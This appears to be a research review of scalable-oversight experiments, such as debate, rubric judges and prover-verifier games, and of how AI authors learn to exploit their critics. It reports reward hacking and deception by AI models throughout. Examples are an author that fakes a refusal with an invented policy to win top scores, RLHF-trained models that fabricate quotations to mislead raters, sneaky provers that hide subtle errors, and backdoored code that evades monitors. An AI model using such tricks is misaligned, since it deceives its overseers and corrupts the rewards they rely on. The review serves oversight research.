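Engels and colleagues give each model two ratings for each game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. A player has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers relate these ratings to general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They model each rating as flat until a player is capable enough to play at all, then rising in a straight line, and flattening once extra ability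 no longer helps, as in tic-tac-toe.

Both accounts fit this model. Suppose each point of general ability adds *a* points to an overseer's rating and *b* points to an opponent's. If *a* and *b* are equal, the overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference in ability, as the gap account holds. If *b* is zero, only the overseer's ability matters, which is close to the accuracy account. The right account may therefore vary by task.

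Engels and colleagues fitted the two slopes for four games.

- In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not.
- In a simulated escape, where a third model narrated what happened, monitors improved with ability and the AI trying to escape did not.
- In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, both sides improved, the detectors faster.
- In a coding game, models that hid backdoors in programs improved faster than the models that inspected the code.

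Only the coding game shows a clear advantage for stronger opponents. Even there, the stronger models were mainly better at writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. The debate result is weak evidence about a single author facing a judge, because two equally capable debaters take opposite sides and their improvements cancel out.

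The paper calculates the success rate of a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every check does. With slopes of 1, an overseer that has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent succeeds half the time when it directly checks a system 400 points more capable. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Splitting it into three steps lowers the overall success rate to 56%. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%, so a chain helps only if overseers already have an advantage in the game.

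For a target 400 points above the first overseer, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain of overseers succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the coding game and 9.4% in the simulated escape. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. More importantly, the researchers prompted their models to evade oversight rather than training them to. The estimates therefore describe how often an overseer beats an opponent that has not been trained against it, whereas an author rewarded by a critic is trained against that critic.

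### When a critic knows more than the judge

A developer can give a weak judge a written critique from a stronger model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether this helps. In each of five pairings, one model wrote both the answers and the critiques, and a weaker model judged the answers. The baseline was consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were programming problems and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

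Each judge's score is its *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. An F1 score combines the share of a class's items that a judge finds with how often the judge is right when it names that class. Averaging the two classes keeps a judge from doing well by accepting every answer.

| Author and critic / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks for itself |
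|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairings gained from debate. The first and fourth pairings have almost the same difference, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only the first gained. Elasky and colleagues instead compared how well the critic and the judge each classified answers as right or wrong, with the judge seeing only the answer. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that gained. In the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly worse than the judge, and in the last pairing it was only 0.7 points better.

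The judge also has to check the critique instead of taking it on trust. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the question itself after reading the debate. In the gpt-oss pairing, that share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% with a critic, so the judge did less checking of its own when a critic was present.

Where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This improvement matters for a training reward because authors exploit wrong answers that judges accept. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points.

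The critic's advantage plausibly predicts which pairings gain, but five pairings are too few to establish this, particularly as the three that gained were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues only labelled finished answers and did not train an author on the labels. An author trained that way might learn to make errors that the critic misses, which would reduce the advantage they measured.

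### People and weaker models as judges

Benchmarks suggest that non-experts trail a strong model by more than another recent model does, so on the gap account they should be the worst judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known topics in science and technology. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate.

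Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy it barely changed (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

The title overstates the contrast. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic, which gave the people much more room to improve than the models. After the debate, all the proprietary models were still right far more often than the people. Carro and colleagues tried to give models a similar starting point by instructing them to hold a false belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of misinformed Gemini 2.5 Pro judges from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered that of misinformed Sonnet 4 judges from 13.1% to 8.1%. But the prompts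 asked the models both to keep to a perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so the results may partly reflect which instruction a model followed.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debater and judge is intermediate, because a judge close to the debater has little to learn and a very weak one cannot follow the argument. They did not vary the gap directly, and they call this interpretation tentative. The human judges' improvement does not fit it well, since the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. Being wrong about a fact is also a different weakness from being unable to check a proof, because a debate can correct a factual error by supplying the fact.

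### Errors that critics share with authors

Two critics can be equally accurate and still differ in how often they reward a particular author's mistakes. Suppose each accepts 20% of wrong answers, but one misses exactly the errors that the author tends to make. From the start, that critic will reward mistakes that the other would have caught.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured such overlap. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement exaggerates their similarity. Their measure is

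(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same wrong answer. The measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing reference answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correct on 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The bias also extended to models outside the judge's own family, so choosing a critic from another developer may not remove it.

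The problem may also grow as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had trained them. This evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers did not train an author against a judge.

The GSM8K experiment gives limited evidence about what happens under training. Haosen Wang took wrong answers that had fooled each of the three Qwen2.5 judges and showed them to the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. Those that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled Llama more than ordinary wrong answers did. Those that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges fooled it to some extent, as one would expect if capable models share more blind spots. Yet belonging to the same model family did not decide the outcome. Both authors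 were Qwen models, and the Qwen judge was the hardest to exploit of the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on these answers may have outweighed any errors it shared with the authors.

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion within a panel of seven judges from several models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while discussion within a panel of seven copies of Sonnet 4 changed it from 50.9% to 48.1%. Expanding panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the gain.

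### Authors far stronger than every critic

None of these experiments trained an author far stronger than its critic. The closest evidence comes from a study by Goel and colleagues, who fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on fixed labels produced by models of 1 to 3 billion. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models gained more where the two models' errors differed. This shows that a model trained by a weaker one can learn more than the weaker model's mistakes. But the smaller models had already been trained on each task and began ahead of the larger ones. A model that learns from fixed labels also cannot search for answers that its supervisor wrongly accepts.

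The results from small authors might not extend to strong ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* cites 2022 experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes with abrupt changes in behaviour. Testing two author sizes cannot rule out a similar abrupt change in stronger authors.

The two accounts may also merge at large gaps, because a critic's accuracy depends on which author's answers it judges. All four judges tested on both Qwen authors had a lower AUC on the larger author's answers, by 0.01 to 0.07 for a threefold increase in size. If that trend continued, a critic that seemed accurate on a weak author's answers would be much less accurate on a strong author's, and the gap would cause harm by lowering accuracy. Researchers could measure how fast AUC falls by testing a series of ever smaller critics on a large author's answers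 to mathematics problems with an answer key. The fall need not be steady, since a stronger author makes fewer mistakes on easy problems and developers will give it harder ones. In the limit, the critic scores the author's wrong answers as highly as its right ones before any training, and the AUC is 0.5. The reward would then favour whatever else raises the critic's scores from the first step of training.

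## Experiments without an answer key: gains in persuasion without gains in quality

Essays and medical advice have no answer key, so researchers check the critic against human raters, a stronger model or a second list of criteria. Hurried raters can miss errors, and the stronger model or second list may miss the same errors as the critic, so an AI author that exploits the critic can appear to be improving.

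### Human raters with a few minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes AI authors more convincing to people. They chose tasks with an answer key so they could check the raters' judgments as well as the AI authors' work. On QuALITY, which has questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, the author picked one of two answers and argued for it. On APPS, which has programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, it wrote a program. Both author models had 7 billion parameters.

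The rewards imitated human approval, and none involved a written critique. For QuALITY, the reward was a score from a model trained either on people's verdicts on such arguments (the task-specific reward) or on Chatbot Arena votes (the general reward). For APPS, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest unit tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

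Wen and colleagues then showed people outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The 35 QuALITY raters could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The APPS raters, ten students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | False-positive rate | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
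|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. The abstract reports that the false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% on both. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

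The trained QuALITY author invented more believable quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained APPS author wrote tangled programs with few helper functions. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all those tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a classifier applied to a model's internal activations. It detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code almost perfectly (AUC 99.3%), but did hardly better than chance on the authors trained for approval.

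Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reviewed the code and describe serious problems with it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR Blogposts site. During training, the QuALITY author received only about the first 500 tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models, which acted as critics, received no passage at all. Because the author usually couldn't find the right answer and the critic couldn't recognize it, training could only improve how the argument sounded.

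Chandna and colleagues repeated the run with the general reward, using a newer author that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the text cut again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so changing the author or prompt had also made a difference. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain authors in the other two settings. Truncation also affected the APPS run, but less severely, cutting short about a third of the problem descriptions.

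Wen's team responds in a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They argue that truncation is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitated people who have no time to check a long text. This fairly describes some human rating, but the 2024 paper didn't mention either choice and presented its setup as standard practice.

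The false-positive rates still come from real people reading real outputs. They show that an author can become more convincing without becoming more correct when its critic lacks the information to tell right from wrong, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. An automated reviewer that reads a paper but can't rerun its experiments may be in a similar position.

### A gold judge that falls for the same trick

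In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model as the gold measure in an experiment modelled on the 2022 work by Gao and colleagues. Unlike people, such a model can mark thousands of outputs at every stage of training.

1. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. It scored responses to ordinary user requests from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
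2. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Non-reasoning judges gave the score straight away. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score. They then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for coming close to the gold score.
3. Three authors with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.
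4. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored each author's responses to 1,000 new requests.

With non-reasoning judges, most authors eventually received the maximum score from the training judge, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the gold score's fall and raised its peak. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

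With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. These curves alone would suggest that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 of the outputs and found that the author, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, used the same strategy throughout. One request was for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The author refused, writing that platform policy forbade it to write text. It added a marker to suggest that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The gold judge treated the policy as real and gave the response 9 out of 9. The researchers had already warned the judge in its instructions about outputs designed to win a high score, and rewriting the instructions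 to target this trick did not help.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama author won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, more than Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly fewer than OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include mathematics and software problems. A second Llama author, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. This author made up extra requirements that its own response satisfied, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The two Qwen authors did much worse on this benchmark, so the exploit depended partly on the starting model.

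The table compares some of the training judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's | 85.1 | Falls |
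| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rises |

Agreement on a fixed test did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to the usual decline, while a 4-billion-parameter judge with lower agreement led to rising gold scores. The last two judges differed from the others in that they had copied the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that such detailed supervision may be critical. Their data also fit a less welcome explanation, though they do not prove it. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn to be fooled in the same ways, so an author that fools this judge has a good chance of fooling the gold judge too.

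This is awkward for anyone who uses a stronger model as the gold measure. As in the 2022 experiments, the gap between the two scores leaves out any exploit that works on both models. Developers often train a critic on a stronger model's labels and then evaluate the author with that same model, which makes shared exploits more likely. Choosing a different evaluator should help, but GPT-4.1 was a different model with a different task and it still failed. (It also comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so it may not have been very independent.)

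The gap account doesn't easily explain the result either, since the author was much smaller than the gold judge it fooled. A human reader would have spotted the problem in seconds, because the response contained no essay. Reading a sample of outputs takes little effort and protects against exploits this crude, though it would be much less effective against the fabricated quotations in the QuALITY experiment.

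### Rubrics: wrong ticks and missing criteria

One way to make a judge harder to fool is to break its task into small checks. A *rubric* lists criteria for a particular request, each with a weight. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the met criteria's share of the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and third earns 0.7.

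In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 author on medical and science questions. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was also Liu and colleagues' gold judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the reference judgments. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

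Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria for which the training judge had newly given the author credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

They also trained medical authors with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, whatever the author's size. This is some of the best evidence so far against the idea that a stronger author automatically exploits a given critic faster. However, it comes from one family of authors, one judge and one run of each size.

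The panel's 53,447 rejections were of three kinds. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for part of what the criterion required, such as ticking "names the drug and its dose" for a response that named only the drug. In 35%, it credited something that the response implied but didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The AI authors led the judge to make more of the mistakes it was already prone to, unlike Liu and colleagues' AI authors, which discovered a new trick.

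A more accurate judge ticks fewer rubric items wrongly, but it can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this by having the same three panel members compare answers from the medical author trained with the strong judge with those of the untrained model, both with and without the rubric. The panel members preferred the trained author on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

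The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The trained author met 42.5% of the criteria for what to include, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the criteria for what to avoid, down from 51.6%. Its answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the author with different weights.

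A second rubric may not reveal the problem. HealthBench is a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It did reveal the effect of the weak judge, as the author's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. But the score of the author trained with the strong judge kept improving, even though the panel, judging without criteria, preferred the untrained model on HealthBench questions too. HealthBench also gives most of its weight (76%) to things a response should contain, so it misses the same flaws as the training rubrics.

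The judgments made without a rubric are open to doubt because all three judges are language models, which may give more weight to brevity than a patient would. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel's agreement with human experts on individual criteria was within the range of the experts' agreement with each other, but this doesn't validate the panel's overall preferences. Their medical runs may also have been too short to show the worst case. The AI authors in Liu and colleagues' experiments needed at least 700 steps to find the fake refusal, although the two training setups differ too much for a direct comparison.

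Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the AI author isn't always optimizing for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge so they can identify when an AI author starts to exploit one. They don't need an answer key because they already know the judge's flaw, but their method can't uncover biases that nobody planted.

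### Revision without any training

An author model's writing can also diverge from human judgment within a single conversation, even though the model's weights stay fixed. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* used one model as both author and judge, starting from 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the current version for grammar, depth, detail and style and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote the essay. Three human annotators scored each version by the same criteria. No annotator saw more than one version from the same series of rewrites.

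With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People saw continued improvement only in grammar. With GPT-4, the judge still scored too high, but the human scores rose in later rounds.

The conversation seems to have caused much of the inflation. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier exchanges, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions, and it grew when they shared a longer history. The researchers suspect that a shared context leads the author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. They didn't test an author and judge from different models.

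A developer could therefore score the final draft with a fresh copy of the judge, which takes very little compute. This would not have caught the fake refusals, since Liu and colleagues' gold judge gave them full marks even though it scored each response by itself. The revision experiment is also small and uses models from 2023, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones.

### Explanations that make wrong answers acceptable

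The QuALITY raters read an answer together with an argument for it, so their verdicts mix the effects of both. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the explanation. They tested 14 judges that can read images, without training any of them. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures chosen to provoke false descriptions. Each judge saw the image, the question and a candidate answer, but no reference answer.

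The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when the answers came without an explanation, and 29.7% when GPT-5.4 mini had added a short justification. The rate was 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 29.9% with arguments built on 41 deliberate persuasion techniques. Ordinary explanations reduced rejections about as much as attempts to manipulate the judge did. When given a plausible explanation, judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had at first called definitely incorrect.

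The judges also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6% with a short justification, down from 23.3%). Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to distinguish a judge that has become worse at telling right from wrong from one that has become more lenient. If W and C are the shares of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

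- discriminability: d′ = z(W) − z(C)
- criterion: c = ½[z(W) + z(C)], where a lower value means a more lenient judge.

The average rates give d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46 without explanations, and d′ = 0.61 and c = −0.84 with short justifications. Explanations therefore made the judges more lenient (lower c) without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Averaging over the individual judges leads to the same conclusion. The change barely shows in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, making up for most of the extra wrong ones.

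If explanations raised the scores of all answers equally, an author trained with GRPO would stop gaining from them once every answer included one, but a system that keeps whatever the critic accepts would immediately let through more wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if an author also learned which explanations work best on its particular judge.

The effect depends on the explanation's content. Generic text with no specific support made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Persuasive explanations also misled judges on easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these correctly on their own, but the explanations lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

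Two of the newest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when these came with explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions. Explanations affected open-weight judges the most, lowering their rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told to be conservative or to answer the question themselves first. But the results varied widely. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for one open-weight judge and lowered it by 1 point for another.

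## Experiments that retrain the critic on the author's new outputs

When an author learns to exploit a critic, a developer can collect the outputs that fooled the critic, label them and retrain the critic on them. After a single fix, the author may just learn a different exploit, as Lyu and colleagues found when they blocked one pattern. Several teams have therefore retrained the critic repeatedly during training.

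1. Sample outputs from the current author.
2. Label each one as right or wrong, or give it a mark.
3. Update the critic on these labels, usually together with older examples.
4. Resume training the author against the updated critic, then sample again.

Gao and colleagues predicted a benefit from using fresh critics. That benefit requires each new critic to be as reliable on the new outputs as the first critic was on the old ones, and this reliability depends on the training labels.

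In the earlier example of 100 proofs, the frozen critic ended up accepting 24 correct proofs and 56 wrong ones. If a developer now retrains the critic on those 80 proofs, the result depends on who or what labels them.

- An answer key, if one existed, would mark all 56 wrong proofs as wrong.
- People would find the errors that they had the time and skill to find.
- A stronger model might catch 42 of the 56. The other 14 would enter the training data as correct proofs, so the new critic would learn to accept proofs like them, and the author would have a reason to write more.
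- The critic's own verdicts would label all 56 as correct, and retraining would only reinforce its mistakes. Labels from the critic can help only if the developer gets better judgments from it than it gave during training, for example by running it many times on each proof.

### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the loop at OpenAI with an answer key, to train an author whose solutions people could easily check. The authors and critics (provers and verifiers in the paper) came from the GPT-4 family and worked on grade-school word problems. One author model played two roles, assigned at random in its prompt. As the *helpful* author, it had to convince the critic with correct solutions, and as the *sneaky* author, with wrong ones.

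Each round began by training the critic to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training data mixed solutions from the starting author with solutions from earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. The author then trained against the new critic by reinforcement learning. Both models restarted from their original weights each round, so only the critic's training data changed.

The author's reward depended on the critic's score and on whether the solution matched the answer key. A solution that scored below the average for its problem and role received a reward of −1. A solution that scored above the average received its margin over the average if it suited the role (correct for the helpful author, incorrect for the sneaky one), and the negative of that margin if it did not. A correct solution two points above average therefore gave the helpful author a reward of 2 and the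 sneaky author a reward of −2.

In the first few rounds, the sneaky author learned to write wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful author's correct ones. This took longer in later rounds. The two roles shared weights, so interference between them might have caused the delay. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky authors against the critics from five rounds, with three different rewards. When the critic had a hundredth of the author's pretraining compute, no attack on a critic from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A critic with a thousandth of the author's compute remained exploitable under two of the three rewards until round 4.

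The researchers also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained an author on the answer key alone, it solved many more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. With the helpful author, the contractors' speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting author's, and more of them were correct. The helpful author still solved fewer problems than the one trained on the key alone, a gap that the paper calls a legibility tax.

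The sneaky author's errors also became harder for people to spot, according to a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues warn may be flawed. Over the rounds, its solutions went from containing several obvious mistakes to containing a single subtle one, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. The loop produces a more robust critic and, as a by-product, a model better at hiding mistakes.

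The critic's size affected the results, but not as the gap account would predict. Critics with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the author's compute all produced much the same pattern. When the critic had only a ten-thousandth of the author's compute, training became unstable, and the author ended up weak and hard to follow. When the critic was as large as the author, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the author solved many problems but wrote solutions that were hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that an author similar to its critic can more easily predict the critic's mistakes, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

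Another set of runs comes closest to ordinary training against a critic. The author was assigned no role and was rewarded only with the critic's score. Each round continued until the author's accuracy fell below 20%. The researchers then retrained the critic on correct and wrong solutions from every stage of that collapse, labeled using the answer key. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and some critics eventually lasted all 8,000 steps without a collapse. Critics with between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the author's compute benefited most. However, these critics did not always become more robust to the sneaky authors. Another pilot study, which may also be flawed, found no significant change in how well people could judge the solutions.

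These results depend on easy problems with known answers. Later projects have tried to run the loop without an answer key.

### Proofs marked by experts, then by the critic

Shao and colleagues first trained the critic in DeepSeek's proof system on marks from human experts. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, generated proofs with an earlier model and had experts mark a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The critic's reward was 1 − |critic's mark − expert's mark|, as long as its response followed the required format.

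A critic can earn this reward in full by giving 0 to a proof that deserves 0 and inventing a fault to justify the mark. To prevent this, experts also graded the critic's written analyses. Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, a second critic that checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the mark. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average meta-verifier score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks remained as accurate as before. Because the critic was rewarded for raising that score, part of the gain could come from exploiting the meta-verifier.

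The author had a different weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well as good proofs:

reward = 0.76 × critic's mark + 0.24 × (1 − |author's own mark − critic's mark|) × quality of the self-assessment.

The critic, which had also learned the meta-verifier's task, gave both the mark and the quality score. If the self-assessment receives the full quality score, the rewards are as follows.

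| Critic's mark | Author's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

An author that admits a fatal error earns 0.24 instead of nothing if the critic has also found the error. But if the critic has missed it and given the proof full marks, the author earns 1.00 for claiming that the proof is perfect and only 0.76 for correctly scoring it 0. The formula rewards the author for agreeing with the critic, so it encourages honesty only when the critic is right.

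As the author improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to mark its proofs. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by showing them several of the critic's analyses of each proof, then automated the labelling.

1. The critic analyses a proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
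3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest mark that it received, that mark becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives checking, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure can produce better labels than a single verdict. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of finding a certain error, 32 analyses will find it at least once 97% of the time, and training on the label can teach the critic to find such errors more reliably. Repetition also produces more false alarms. If each analysis of a correct proof independently has a 5% chance of inventing a fault, 32 analyses will invent at least one 81% of the time, so the meta-verifier has to check the reported faults. Extra analyses do not help if the critic never notices a certain kind of error. A proof whose only errors are of that kind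 receives a label of 1, and the critic trains on it as an example of a correct proof.

The automated labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks. The author started each round from the critic's weights, and from the second round onwards the critic started from a model that combined the skills of both. Kirchner and colleagues' results with equal-sized models suggest that using such similar models as author and critic could be a disadvantage, but a proof critic much weaker than the author might be unable to follow the argument at all.

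The strongest evidence of real improvement comes from experts who graded DeepSeek's competition proofs and found full solutions to 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 of the critic's checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. So the critic's judgments still tracked quality at the end of training, at least on these problems. Shao and colleagues did not compare the system with one trained against a frozen critic, so the scores do not show how much retraining contributed.

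### Reward models trained on their own failures

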